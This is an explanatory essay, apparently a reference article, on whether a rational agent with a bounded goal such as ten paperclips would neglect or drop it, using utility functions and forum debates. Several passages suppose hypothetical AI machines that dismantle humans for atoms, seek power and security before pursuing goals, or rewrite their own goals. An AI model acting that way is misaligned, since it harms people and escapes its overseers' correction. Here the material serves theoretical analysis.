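# Can a bounded goal be traded off against other values, and would a rational agent let it go?

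## What is a bounded goal, and what does it mean to trade it off?

A bounded goal is one that an agent can fully meet, such as making ten paperclips, after which more paperclips add nothing. One argument is that an agent that also values other things will give the paperclips less and less priority, down to zero, because they don't help with its other objectives. The usual reply is that an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake doesn't need them to serve any other purpose, and that a rational agent protects whatever it wants for its own sake.

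An "agent" here is anything that chooses its actions by their expected results, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Most of the writing on the question concerns artificial agents, since a programmer could in principle give one a goal as odd as having ten paperclips. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "priority", which can mean how much an agent cares about something or how much of its resources it devotes to it. Distinguishing the two meanings requires a few terms from decision theory.

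### Goals, weights and costs

A final goal, also called a terminal goal, is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something the agent pursues only because it helps with another goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) gives the example of filing a tax return. Hardly anyone cares about tax returns, but filing one avoids trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else a person wants. If the tax were abolished, the person would have no reason to file. A final goal doesn't depend on another goal in this way, and it can be almost anything. Bostrom's examples include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the decimals of pi.

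A goal is final if the agent wants it for its own sake. The agent doesn't have to value it above everything else or want it forever. An agent can have several final goals, and care a great deal about one and only slightly about another.

To handle several goals at once, decision theorists use a utility function: a rule that gives every outcome a number, so that the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. Take an agent that values paperclips and stamps and thinks one paperclip worth two stamps. Its utility function could be

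utility = 2 × (number of paperclips) + (number of stamps).

This agent can be described as having two goals or as having the single goal of making that sum large, and both descriptions predict the same choices. The 2 is the weight on paperclips, meaning how much one unit of that goal counts relative to one unit of another. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so an agent with weights of 4 and 2 would rank every outcome exactly as this one does.

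Weights matter when resources are scarce. Resources the agent uses for paperclips can't be used for stamps, and the stamps it gives up are the opportunity cost of the paperclips. A summary of the case for worrying about AI published by Econlib (2016) applies this idea to a machine that wants only paperclips. For that machine, leaving a human alive has an opportunity cost, measured in the paperclips it could have made from the human's atoms, so it could have reason to kill people without hating them.

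Some agents are designed without weights. *Agent Design Space*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, separates agents with a simple goal from agents with richer preferences. A simple goal is a statement that the agent wants to be true at the end, for instance that Sam has coffee. This goal is bounded in the sense used here, since once Sam has coffee there is nothing left to do. The textbook's example of richer preferences is a doctor, who must trade off suffering, life expectancy, quality of life, cost and the risk of a lawsuit because these always conflict somewhere. The agent in the paperclip dispute doesn't fit neatly into either group, because its goal resembles the coffee goal but it has to weigh that goal against other values, as the doctor weighs hers.

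### Where the paperclips come from

The paperclip example began as a story about an agent whose goal had no limit. The Alignment Forum's wiki page *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* credits it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, who mentioned it on the Extropians mailing list. In the earliest known message, from March 2003, Yudkowsky refers only in passing to a machine devoted to endless paperclips. That summer Bostrom presented *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the paper that made the example widely known. He wrote that a superintelligence might have as its sole goal "to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and might turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into factories for them. Bostrom must have written the paper some time before he presented it, so the dates do not settle who thought of paperclips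 first.

The two men also drew different lessons. In Bostrom's version, well-meaning programmers make a mistake when they design the machine's goals. According to the Alignment Forum page, Yudkowsky later said he had meant that people try to give the machine some other goal, but its internal processes settle on an arbitrary one. The example deliberately uses paperclips because they are dull, nobody has strong feelings about them, and nobody is likely to build such a machine.

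How the agent came by its goal makes no difference to whether it would later neglect that goal. The shape of the goal does. Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an encyclopaedia entry on the thought experiment, makes utility linear in the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds that each one lasts. Linear means that the billionth paperclip adds as much as the first. There is never a point at which the agent has enough, so if it also valued stamps, the two goals would compete for every gram of matter for as long as both lasted. (The entry also speaks of a "bounded maximizer". There the word describes the agent, which has limited power to work out consequences. Its appetite for paperclips is still unlimited.)

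An agent with a bounded goal may want only a fixed number of something. In a footnote to his 2012 paper, Bostrom describes an agent whose goal is "to make 32 paperclips" and argues that it might keep checking its count indefinitely if doing so didn't require giving up anything else it cared about. Apart from that possibility, the goal requires a limited amount of resources and leaves the rest for other uses. Whether such a goal is more or less likely to be neglected than an unlimited one depends on the details of the target. Needing few resources may protect it, but it may also be easier to neglect because the most it can add to the agent's utility is small.

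### Three kinds of target

"Ten paperclips" is ambiguous between at least three instructions.

The agent might want at least ten paperclips, in which case an eleventh makes no difference. It might want exactly ten, in which case having too many fails the goal just as having too few does. Or it might want to get as close to ten as possible, so that nine is better than eight and eleven is as good as nine.

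The first of these also requires deciding whether a partial result has any value. An agent might treat nine paperclips as a complete failure, or it might give itself credit for each one up to the tenth. The table gives the number each rule assigns to four outcomes, with the maximiser in the top row for comparison. The numbers can be compared only within a row.

| What the agent wants | 0 paperclips | 7 | 10 | 13 |
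|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many as possible | 0 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| At least 10, all or nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| At least 10, with credit for each up to 10 | 0 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Exactly 10, all or nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The nearer to 10 the better | −10 | −3 | 0 | −3 |

These differences affect what the agent does. If thirteen paperclips turn up on its desk, an agent that wants at least ten leaves them alone, while one that wants exactly ten has a reason to destroy three. If the paperclip machine sometimes jams, the first agent can order a few spares as insurance, but the second would risk ending up with more than ten by doing the same.

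The rows also imply different behavior when the agent can't reach its target. Suppose it has enough wire for seven paperclips and can't get more. Under either all-or-nothing rule, seven paperclips are worth no more than zero, so the agent may as well use the wire for something else. Under the rules with partial credit, the seventh paperclip is worth as much as the first. So an agent that "gave up on its paperclips" may have responded sensibly to a target it couldn't reach, while still caring about paperclips as much as before.

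### Rates of exchange and strict priority

Trading one goal off against another means accepting less of the first in return for enough of the second. An agent that assigns weights to its goals is willing to make such trades. If a paperclip is worth two stamps to it, it would give up a paperclip for three stamps but not for one, and it would give up any of its paperclips for enough stamps.

By contrast, an agent that gives its paperclip target strict priority will not accept nine paperclips instead of ten in exchange for three stamps, or even a billion. No gain in the lower goal makes up for any loss in the higher one. Mathematicians call this ordering lexicographic because it works like a dictionary, which sorts words by their first letter and uses the second only to break ties. Likewise, stamps matter to this agent only when it compares plans that do equally well on paperclips.

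An agent can give a bounded goal strict priority and still pursue a second goal. Once it has its ten paperclips, all plans that keep them are tied on the first goal, so it chooses among those plans by how many stamps they yield. If the agent instead puts collecting an unlimited number of stamps first, it will never finish, and paperclips will matter only when plans yield equally many stamps.

When people say that an agent "prioritises" one thing over another, they may mean that it gives the first more weight or that it ranks the first strictly above the second. A doctor who prioritises life expectancy over cost probably still has a rate of exchange between them, even if she is reluctant to state it. The argument that the paperclips sink towards zero means something different in each case, because a goal with a low rank may never affect a decision, whereas one with a low weight always counts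 a little.

### A hundred units of resources

Most of this discussion can use one example, an agent with 100 units of resources, each of which can make one paperclip or one stamp. The agent wants at least ten paperclips, and each one up to the tenth adds value. It also wants as many stamps as it can get. Both goals are final, and neither object helps the agent get the other. For now, the agent chooses once and knows exactly what each unit will produce.

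Write *p* for the number of paperclips, *s* for the number of stamps and *w* for the weight on a paperclip, with a stamp counting as 1. The agent's utility is

*w* × min(*p*, 10) + *s*, where *p* + *s* can be at most 100.

The expression min(*p*, 10) stands for whichever of the two numbers is smaller, so paperclips beyond the tenth add nothing.

If *w* is 2, an agent that makes only stamps scores 100. Ten paperclips and ninety stamps score 20 + 90 = 110. An eleventh paperclip would lower the score to 109, because it would replace a stamp and add no points. So the agent makes only ten paperclips and uses the other ninety units to make stamps.

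An agent that put its ten paperclips strictly first would also make ten paperclips and ninety stamps, so an observer who saw only that result could not tell the two agents apart. They would choose differently if wire became scarce and each paperclip took three units. The strict agent would still make ten paperclips, using thirty units and leaving seventy for stamps. The agent with the weight of 2 would make no paperclips and a hundred stamps, because each paperclip would take the place of three stamps but be worth only two.

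### Starving a goal and removing it

At the higher price, the second agent devotes nothing to its paperclip goal, so *p* drops to 0. The agent still has the goal, because *w* is still 2. It values paperclips just as much as it did before, but now finds them too expensive.

Starving a goal means giving it few or no resources while still valuing it. Removing a goal means changing the agent so that it no longer values the thing, which in the formula means setting *w* to 0. Programmers might do this from outside, or an agent able to edit its own program might do it to itself. People use "deprioritise" for both, and ordinarily both look the same because the agent makes a hundred stamps and no paperclips.

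Except in unusual situations, an agent that has lost its paperclip goal behaves just like one that still has the goal but devotes no resources to it. If both were offered a free paperclip, with no need to give up stamps or find storage, the agent that still has the goal would take it because it values the paperclip at 2, while the other would be indifferent. If the price of wire fell back to one unit, the agent with the goal would immediately go back to making ten paperclips, while the other would carry on with its stamps.

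Computer scientists have built this distinction into formal models of agents. In Khan and Lespérance's *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change* (2010), an agent keeps a ranked list of goals that may conflict, whereas most earlier models treated all goals as equally important. At each step, the agent goes down the list from the top and adopts every goal that is compatible with what it knows and with the goals it has already adopted. A goal that fails this test becomes inactive but stays on the list, and the agent tests it again whenever the world changes.

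Khan and Lespérance give the example of an agent that wants, in order of priority, to be rich always, to get a doctorate eventually and to be happy always. The agent believes that a doctorate is incompatible with being rich and also with being happy, so it pursues wealth and happiness, and the doctorate is inactive. If wealth becomes impossible while the doctorate stays within reach, then under the framework's rules the doctorate becomes active again and happiness, which ranks below it, becomes inactive. The doctorate stays on the agent's list of goals however long it is outranked. To remove it permanently, the agent would have to perform a separate action that Khan and Lespérance call "drop".

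The framework only partly fits the paperclip case. It ranks goals strictly, with no rates of exchange between them, and one goal blocks another by logically conflicting with it, whereas paperclips and stamps only compete for the same budget. But the framework does show that an agent can neglect a goal completely, for as long as circumstances require, without changing what it values. So even if an agent will spend nothing on paperclips, it takes a separate argument to show that it will stop wanting them.

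To show that the agent will starve the goal, one has to show that each unit of resources does more for the agent when it goes to stamps. This depends on the weight the agent gives each goal and the resources each item takes, so it can vary between agents. Showing that the agent will remove the goal requires a different argument, that it would choose to become a different agent when judging by its current utility function, which still values paperclips. Bostrom argued in 2003 that such a choice would generally be irrational. If he is right, a rational agent would generally keep the weight *w*, but it might still make no paperclips.

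## Is being useless to other goals a reason to drop a goal?

One common argument for neglecting the paperclips skips the comparison of weights and prices. It relies only on the fact that paperclips do nothing for anything else the agent wants. There appears to be no standard published version. People make the argument piecemeal in forum comments, and the pieces add up to this:

1. The agent has several final goals, one of which is to have ten paperclips.
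2. The agent ranks each goal by how much it contributes to the rest.
3. Paperclips contribute nothing to the rest.
4. So the priority of the paperclips falls to zero.

The earliest statement along these lines seems to be an April 2012 comment by davidad, then a graduate student, under his post *Why I Moved from AI to Neuroscience* on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. He expected an AI with a "compulsion" to make paperclips to either put the compulsion on hold or get rid of it. He later marked the comment as one he no longer endorsed.

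An unnamed opponent quoted by Gerardus Mercator, a commenter on the same forum, puts the argument most clearly. The opponent wrote that any energy a machine uses on paperclips is energy it doesn't use to protect itself from comets, aliens and other threats, and asked, "Why is it rational to give less than 100% for self-preservation?" The opponent's reason was that all other priorities rely on survival.

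Neither comment matches the numbered argument exactly. The opponent's machine wants only paperclips, and davidad doubted that paperclips could be a real goal for a very intelligent machine. But the opponent clearly ranks goals by how useful they are to other goals. The argument depends on that rule, and its conclusion follows if the agent ranks its goals that way.

### Ranking an end as if it were a means

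Dropping a goal because it serves no other goal works well for most items on a to-do list, since most of them are means to something else. Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) explains why this rule fails for ends. In his example, an agent must decide whether to give a sister penicillin for pneumonia. The decision depends on the possible actions, the possible outcomes, the utility of each outcome, and the probability of each outcome given each action. The sister's survival has a utility of 1 and her death has a utility of 0. She has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. An action's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability, which is 0.9 for giving penicillin and 0.3 for doing nothing, so the agent gives her the penicillin.

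The utility function includes the sister's life but not penicillin. Penicillin's value comes entirely from the probabilities, so if the agent learned that it made pneumonia worse, the agent would stop wanting to give her any, without any change to its utility function. Yudkowsky also describes someone who is about to drive to the supermarket for chocolate when the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the shop's stock. The person puts the car keys back because the trip would no longer get them chocolate.

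News of that sort can't remove the value of the sister's life, because her survival has a utility of 1 even if it does nothing for the agent's other goals. The ranking rule ignores utilities like this one. It values paperclips only by the probability that they lead to something else, which is how means get their value, and so it implies that the agent has no reason to want them. Yudkowsky compares the value of means and the value of ends to incompatible data types, which a program can't automatically convert from one to the other.

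He also considers a case in which saving the sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. He would then withhold the penicillin, but he doesn't conclude that he valued her life only as a means. He valued it for its own sake, and something larger outweighed it. Similarly, if an agent passes up paperclips for a big enough gain elsewhere, that doesn't show it valued them only as a means.

The example with 100 units of resources shows the mistake. Each paperclip the agent makes means one fewer stamp, so the paperclip's effect on the agent's other goals is −1, which is even worse than the zero in the argument. But the paperclip also adds 2 points of its own, so the total rises by 1. Making ten paperclips loses the agent 10 points from stamps and gains it 20 from paperclips, which is why its total was 110 rather than 100. The ranking rule counts only the 10 lost points, so an agent that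 followed it would make a hundred stamps and end up 10 points worse off by its own standard.

Ranking each goal by its contribution to the total would make the rule sensible, but it would also make the third step false, because paperclips supply 20 of the 110 points. The argument uses "contributes" in two senses. Paperclips are useless only in the sense that they don't contribute to the other goals, but uselessness is a reason to drop a goal only if it means the goal doesn't contribute to what the agent wants overall.

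The ranking rule also can't explain why the priority would fall gradually. Paperclips are as useless for collecting stamps on the first day as on the thousandth, so an agent that counted this as a reason against making them would never have started. A gradual decline would need something that changes over time, such as the price of wire or the other things the agent could do with its resources.

The argument may appeal to people partly because they imagine they could persuade the agent. Arbital's *You can't get more paperclips that way* describes this temptation using a machine whose only goal is more paperclips. People think of reasons for it to spare humanity, such as that humans could trade with it and make paperclips for it. Trade would produce some paperclips, but the machine would take the humans apart and use their atoms because that would produce more. Instead of thinking about how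 to persuade the machine, the entry recommends picturing a device that outputs whatever leads to the most paperclips.

The same exercise works for the agent with two goals if the device instead outputs whatever leads to the highest total of paperclip points and stamp points. Told that paperclips don't help it get stamps, the agent still makes ten paperclips and ninety stamps, because its calculation already included that fact.

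### Why the stamps would have to go too

If an agent drops its paperclip goal because paperclips don't help it get stamps, it should also drop its stamp goal, because stamps don't help it get paperclips. It would then have no goals, and so no reason to prefer a hundred stamps to a hundred paperclips, or either of them to doing nothing. This is probably the simplest reason to reject the ranking rule, because it doesn't depend on the weights.

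Adding more goals doesn't solve the problem. Suppose good health helps the agent travel, travel helps it find stamps, and finding stamps helps with no other goal. Finding stamps then gets zero priority. Travel serves only that goal, so it gets zero too, and so does health, which serves only travel.

A circle of goals that support one another doesn't give an agent a reason to pursue any of them, because contributing to a goal only matters if the agent already has some reason to care about that goal. Suppose health helps the agent to work, and work pays for the agent's health care. If health gets *a* times the priority of work, and work gets *b* times the priority of health, then health must have *ab* times its own priority. Unless *ab* equals 1, both priorities must be zero. If *ab* does equal 1, any level of priority fits the rule, including zero.

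A defender could exempt one goal from the rule by counting stamps for their own sake and judging paperclips by what they do for stamps. Paperclips would then fall to zero, but only because stamps had become the agent's sole final goal, which contradicts the first step of the argument. The argument also gives no reason to exempt stamps rather than paperclips.

Survival may look like a better candidate, since it helps with nearly everything, and Mercator's opponent chose it. Mercator replied with a formula that scores each strategy by the expected number of paperclips at each moment, summed over all future time. A machine that devotes all its effort to preserving itself never makes a paperclip and scores zero. If it instead makes one paperclip as quickly as possible and then turns all its effort to survival, it scores *p* × *x*, where *p* is the chance that it makes the paperclip and *x* is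 how long the paperclip is expected to last. With a 0.9 chance and an expected thousand years, for example, the score is 900 paperclip-years.

The second strategy scores higher whenever both numbers are above zero, even though the machine presumably doesn't survive as long. Survival isn't in the formula, so it matters only as far as it leads to paperclips.

Mercator was discussing a machine that wants unlimited paperclips, but the reply also works for a bounded goal. An agent that survives forever without making a paperclip has made no progress towards its goal of ten. Mercator did accept that the machine might first put a great deal of effort into gaining power and security, and expected it to turn to its goals once it felt safe enough, so the reply is compatible with a long delay. For the agent that also wants stamps, staying alive helps with both goals, so the usefulness of survival is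 no reason to favour the stamps over the paperclips.

### Two goals written as one

Whether the agent has any "other goals" depends partly on how one describes it. In a thread under *siebe's Shortform*, a LessWrong user's page of brief posts, one commenter thought that people usually have several final goals at once, and gave the example of an artist who means to devote her life to art and then falls in love. Another replied that for an idealised agent any two final goals can be combined into one, such as maximising twice the number of paperclips plus the number of stamps. The second commenter also gave an example that isn't a sum, which was to create a black hole if the chance of success is above 20%, and otherwise to collect as many stamps as possible.

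The first commenter took this to mean that the two goals must share some of their methods, as when someone kills two birds with one stone. The other disagreed, saying that the agent makes the same choices under both descriptions and that "It's fine to think of it in either way."

The first commenter mistakenly assumes that goals must help each other to belong together, and the ranking rule depends on the same assumption. Paperclips and stamps don't help each other in the combined total, because the agent just adds up their values.

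Another problem with the rule is that its result depends on how we describe the agent. If we describe the agent as having two goals, paperclips contribute nothing to the other goal, so the rule gives them zero priority. But we can also describe the same agent as having a single goal, in which case there is no other goal for paperclips to contribute to, and each one up to the tenth raises the agent's score. What the agent does can't depend on which of these equivalent descriptions we choose, so the rule can't be a guide to its behavior.

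The commenter who proposed the combined total didn't think it fitted everyone, and added that people are "not well-modeled" as idealised pursuers of final goals. This objection is weaker for agents whose values don't combine into one function. The problem with the stamps still applies to them, because it doesn't depend on adding values together.

### Goals and compulsions

The argument looks better if the paperclips were never really a goal, which is roughly how davidad saw them. He rejected the idea that people could give a superintelligence whatever goal they liked. He thought they could give it a compulsion at most. It might suspend the compulsion while it developed mining, manufacturing and space travel, or it might "rapidly expunge the compulsion through self-modification".

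Putting the compulsion on hold would count as starving it and expunging it as removing it, and the two predictions need different support. davidad's reason for the AI never to turn everything it had into paperclips was that it would then have no chance of making more. An agent that valued paperclips for their own sake would have this reason too, because the reason concerns how many paperclips there will be. Only the prediction that the AI would expunge the compulsion seems to require that the AI didn't value paperclips in the first place.

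JGWeissman, another commenter, answered that human intelligence serves goals that evolution never prepared it for, such as playing chess, building cars and sending people to the moon. Vaniver asked whether these goals were instrumental or terminal. JGWeissman conceded that the distinction isn't always clear in people, but was confident that one could give an AI a utility function that would make it actually work toward making paperclips, whereas davidad's AI had only a compulsion that it would eventually overcome.

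Vaniver thought the human examples looked more like compulsions. People can care a lot about cars, he argued, but if cars stopped serving their purposes, people would abandon them as they did the horse and buggy. Vaniver took davidad to mean that a general intelligence has to care about many things, including planning and the future, so the result might be a thriving civilisation of machines that worshipped paperclips and used them as money. JGWeissman replied that a machine devoted to paperclips would gather resources and improve its knowledge of the world, but because these things helped it make paperclips.

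By the end, Vaniver agreed that paperclips could be a final goal for such a machine, but the two still disagreed about whether the universe it produced would count as dead.

Vaniver was right that cars are poor evidence that one can install any final goal, since people mostly want cars to get somewhere. But this doesn't support the argument for dropping the paperclips, whose premise is that they are a final goal. Human psychology doesn't settle the matter either. In the same thread, davidad cited akrasia, acting against one's own better judgement, as a sign that the notion of a goal is fragile. Vladimir Nesov replied that evolution's designs are messy, so how humans work is only weak evidence about what someone could build on purpose.

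### When the argument is right

If the agent wants paperclips only as a means, the argument is sound. Suppose it collects stamps and makes paperclips to hold the loose pages of its album together. Once it buys a binder, the paperclips no longer help the collection, so the agent should stop making them.

The argument also works if the "goal" was only an instruction. An agent might make ten paperclips because its owner asked for them and it wants to please its owner. If the owner changes his mind, the agent has no reason to continue. Similarly, the agent has a reason to break a habit it never valued if the habit uses up resources.

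Many things are both valuable in themselves and useful for other goals. Suppose the agent values each paperclip at 2 stamps for its own sake, and each one also saves it half a stamp by keeping pages from getting lost, for a total of 2.5. When the binder arrives, the value falls, as the argument implies, but only to 2. Making a paperclip still means giving up one stamp, so the agent keeps making ten.

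It can be hard to tell which of these cases applies. Yudkowsky points out that English uses "want" both for saving a sister's life and for giving her penicillin. Someone who wants to ban guns to reduce crime may take a moment to notice that reducing crime is itself a means, valued for the lives it saves. He suggests finding out what people value for its own sake by asking what they would do in various dilemmas, but warns that a badly chosen dilemma can mislead. So the argument may often be right about things that people sincerely call ends in themselves, because some of these are means whose purpose they have forgotten.

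Designers may also mistakenly believe they have given a machine a final goal when they have given it an instruction that it follows for some other reason. If it later stops making paperclips, that is some evidence that it never valued them for their own sake. But an agent that did value them might also stop if it found a better use for the wire.

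## When does a rational agent give a bounded goal nothing?

An agent that wants ten paperclips for their own sake may still make none, because it can get more of what it values by making stamps. Economists study this kind of choice, usually in shoppers, and their methods show when this happens. It depends on how much value the next paperclip adds compared with the next stamp, and on how both amounts change as the agent gets more.

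### Comparing the next unit

In the running example, the agent has 100 units and makes ten paperclips and ninety stamps when the weight *w* on a paperclip is 2. If *w* is 0.5 instead, that plan scores 5 + 90 = 95, while a hundred stamps score 100, so the agent makes no paperclips.

The agent's choice changes at a weight of 1. To see why, suppose the agent could gain more value than it loses by moving one unit of resources from stamps to paperclips, or from paperclips to stamps. Then its current plan isn't the best one. So if a best plan includes some of both, and values change smoothly, the last unit spent on paperclips must add exactly as much value as the last unit spent on stamps.

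Economists call the amount that one more item adds its marginal value. If the items have different prices, the agent should divide each marginal value by the item's price before comparing them. Oregon State University's textbook chapter *Consumer Choice* gives the usual nickname for these ratios being equal, "equal bang for the buck". The same calculation applies to wire. The agent with a weight of 2 stops making paperclips if each one takes three units of wire, because paperclips then add only two-thirds of a point per unit.

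Sometimes no plan makes the two equal. The lecture notes *Utility Maximization* (2022) call a best choice with some of every good an interior solution, and one with none of at least one good a corner solution. With two goods, a corner solution puts everything into one of them. Another set of notes, *Corner solutions*, describes a driver with $30 who thinks BP's and Exxon's petrol are identical. BP charges $3 a unit and Exxon $2, so the driver buys fifteen units from Exxon and none from BP. If BP cut its price to $2.01, the driver would still buy none from BP.

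The agent with a weight of 0.5 is in the same position as BP's lost customer. Each of its first ten paperclips would add 0.5 and replace a stamp worth 1.

Ten paperclips and ninety stamps is an interior solution, but the marginal values aren't equal there either, because the agent stops at the cap. It would stop at the same place whether the weight on paperclips was 1.01 or 1,000, so an observer who sees ten paperclips learns only that the weight is probably at least 1.

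### All-or-nothing targets

Now suppose that fewer than ten paperclips are worth nothing and that the complete set of ten is worth *V* points. The agent has only two plans worth considering. It can make the set and ninety stamps, for *V* + 90 points, or a hundred stamps, for 100. So it makes the set if *V* is more than 10, the number of stamps it gives up to do so, and makes only stamps if *V* is less than 10.

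The agent has to compare whole plans here, because comparing one unit at a time gives the wrong answer. The first nine paperclips add nothing by themselves, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would never start, even if the full set were worth 1,000.

What the agent already has also matters. If it got seven paperclips without trading any stamps, it would only have to trade three stamps for the three it still needed. An agent that values the full set at five stamps would then complete it, although it wouldn't have started collecting if it had no paperclips.

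Firms face targets of this kind when they sign contracts. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a mining company that has promised customers a fixed amount of its product. It could keep mining as usual, or move most of its workers to a risky exploration that might pay off hugely. Its utility is the value of everything it mines, minus a penalty and the estimated harm to its reputation if it breaks the contracts. Treating the contracts as unbreakable might be too strict, since the managers may accept a breach if the possible payoff is high enough.

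An all-or-nothing target must be worth more to justify an attempt that might fail. If the machine has a chance *q* of completing the set, and the agent uses up ten units whether or not it works, the attempt is worthwhile only if *q* × *V* is more than 10. A set worth 15 is worth attempting with a 70% chance of success (an expected value of 10.5) but not with a 60% chance (an expected value of 9).

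Multiplying a value by its probability in this way rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They showed that an agent whose preferences satisfy four conditions chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain one of these conditions, continuity, as the existence of a break-even point. Someone who likes apples best, then bananas, then chocolate should find some gamble between an apple and chocolate exactly as good as a banana.

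Break-even points also give the numbers in these examples a meaning. If the agent is indifferent between ten stamps for certain and a two-thirds chance of the complete set, then it values the set at 15 stamps. (An agent that puts its paperclips strictly first has no such break-even point.)

### Penalties that grow with the shortfall

An agent might not mind being one paperclip short, but mind a great deal about being ten short. A common way to describe this is a quadratic penalty, which grows with the square of the shortfall. The agent's utility is then

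*s* − *k*(10 − *p*)²,

where *k* sets how severe the penalty is. With no paperclips the penalty is 100*k*, and with nine it is only *k*.

Near any given number of paperclips, one more reduces the penalty by about 2*k*(10 − *p*). The agent should keep making them until this equals 1, the value of a stamp, which gives

*p* = 10 − 1/(2*k*).

When *k* is 0.5, the agent makes nine paperclips, and when *k* is 0.1, it makes five. When *k* is 0.05, the formula gives zero. This also holds for whole paperclips, because the first one would reduce the penalty by 0.95, from 5 to 4.05, but would replace a stamp worth 1.

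The table collects the results so far. The agent has 100 units in every row, and each stamp is worth 1.

| How the agent values paperclips | What the first one adds | Paperclips made | Stamps made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 each, up to ten | 2 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.5 each, up to ten | 0.5 | 0 | 100 |
| 15 for the full set, otherwise nothing | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 5 for the full set, otherwise nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 |
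| Quadratic penalty, *k* = 0.5 | 9.5 | 9 | 91 |
| Quadratic penalty, *k* = 0.1 | 1.9 | 5 | 95 |
| Quadratic penalty, *k* = 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 100 |

Only the agents with a quadratic penalty stop partway. The one that makes nine paperclips has the resources for a tenth but chooses not to make it, because it loses only half a point by being one short.

Some designers deliberately build this slackening into machines. Vamplew and colleagues describe agents that give each objective less weight as they achieve more of it, so they turn to their other objectives instead of pursuing one to excess.

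The units in which designers measure a shortfall can matter as much as the weights. *Shared value economics* (Salas-Molina, Rodríguez-Aguilar and Bistaffa, 2020) describes goal programming, a planning method in which the planner gives each goal a target, divides each miss by the size of its target, and minimizes the weighted total. Dividing by the target favors goals with small targets. If an agent has equally weighted targets of ten paperclips and a hundred stamps, missing one paperclip counts as a 10% failure and missing one stamp as a 1% failure. A paperclip is then in effect worth ten stamps, so the agent makes all ten paperclips.

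The same paper covers distance measures that range from adding up all the misses to counting only the largest. If only the largest counts, the agent stops just past nine paperclips, about 9% short on both goals, so it has an interior solution even without a quadratic penalty.

### What a bigger budget changes

If stamps are always worth 1 each, having more resources doesn't make an agent more willing to make its ten paperclips. When paperclips have a weight of 0.5, an agent with a million units of resources makes a million stamps and no paperclips, because each paperclip would replace a stamp worth twice as much.

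Wealth matters when each additional stamp adds less value than the one before. Suppose that *s* stamps are worth 20 ln(*s*) points, where ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling the collection then always adds about 13.9 points. An extra stamp adds roughly 20/*s* points, which falls to 0.5 when the agent has forty stamps.

So an agent that values paperclips at 0.5 spends its first forty units on stamps. With 30 units, it makes thirty stamps and no paperclips. With 45, it makes forty stamps and five paperclips. With 50 or more, it makes all ten paperclips. With 100, it makes ten paperclips and ninety stamps, as does an agent that gives paperclips a weight of 2 and values stamps linearly.

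*Utility Maximization* works through a similar case, in which a shopper values one good at the logarithm of its quantity and another linearly. The first good costs 1 per unit, the second costs 10, and the shopper has 6 to spend. Equating the marginal value per unit of money gives ten units of the first good and −0.4 of the second. The shopper can't buy a negative amount, so they spend all 6 on the first good. With a budget above 10, the shopper buys exactly ten units of the first good and spends the rest on the second. In the example above, paperclips play the role of the second good until they reach their cap.

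If the paperclip goal has weight *w*, the agent makes 20/*w* stamps before its first paperclip, so a weight of 0.01 means 2,000 stamps come first. But as long as the weight is above zero, the agent will make all ten paperclips if its budget is large enough.

Other goals can raise that budget. If the agent had a thousand separate collections, each worth 20 ln of its size, it would bring each to forty items before spending anything on paperclips at a weight of 0.5, which would take 40,000 units instead of forty. If it kept finding new things to collect as fast as its budget grew, it might never make any paperclips. People who disagree about whether an AI would spare humans disagree partly about whether its other goals have diminishing returns.

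A bounded goal is also more likely to get something if the competing goal is bounded. A practice problem in *Utility Maximization* has a shopper who wants to get as close as possible to an ideal combination, measured by straight-line distance. Suppose the ideal is ten paperclips and fifty stamps. The agent always gives the next unit to whichever goal is further from its target. With 30 units it makes only stamps, since it is still at least twenty short of its stamp target and only ten short of its paperclip target. With 50 units it makes five paperclips and forty-five stamps. With 60 it meets both targets and has no use for more.

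An agent that always makes its ten paperclips uses a smaller share of its resources on them as those resources grow. If the paperclips take ten units, that is 10% of 100 units but only 0.001% of a million. In this sense, the priority of a bounded goal does fall towards zero, which may be what some people have in mind when they predict that the agent will neglect it. But the agent still makes all ten paperclips, so it fully achieves the goal.

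An agent can keep spending the same share of its budget on an unlimited goal. When the shopper in *Utility Maximization* values each good at the logarithm of its quantity, half the budget goes to each, however large the budget becomes. The share spent on a bounded goal must eventually fall as the budget grows, because once the goal is fully met there is nothing left to buy.

### Putting it off

So far the agent has made a single choice. Now suppose it can invest whatever it doesn't spend at 10% a year. It wants ten paperclips, which it values at 2 each, and doesn't mind when it gets them. It plans to make its stamps in year 50, at one unit each.

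Ten units used for paperclips today would otherwise grow to 10 × 1.1⁵⁰, or about 1,174 units, by year 50. Making the paperclips now therefore means giving up about 1,174 stamps for 20 points. The agent would give up eleven stamps if it made them in year 49, and only ten in year 50, so it rationally waits until the last year to make its paperclips.

If there is no last year, the agent faces the same comparison every year, and waiting always comes out better. Each year it intends to make the paperclips later, so it never makes any.

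The agent would also keep postponing the stamps, since it could always have more of them by investing for another year. *The philanthropist’s paradox*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a donor who sets up a trust and tells its executors to invest the money until it can do as much good as possible. They never give it away, because it can always do more good later. Postponement is therefore no reason to expect the agent to neglect paperclips in favour of stamps, since it would end up with neither.

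Waiting gets the agent more stamps, but it doesn't make ten paperclips worth any more. If the agent wanted only the paperclips, it would gain nothing by waiting. It postpones the bounded goal only because it has another use for the money.

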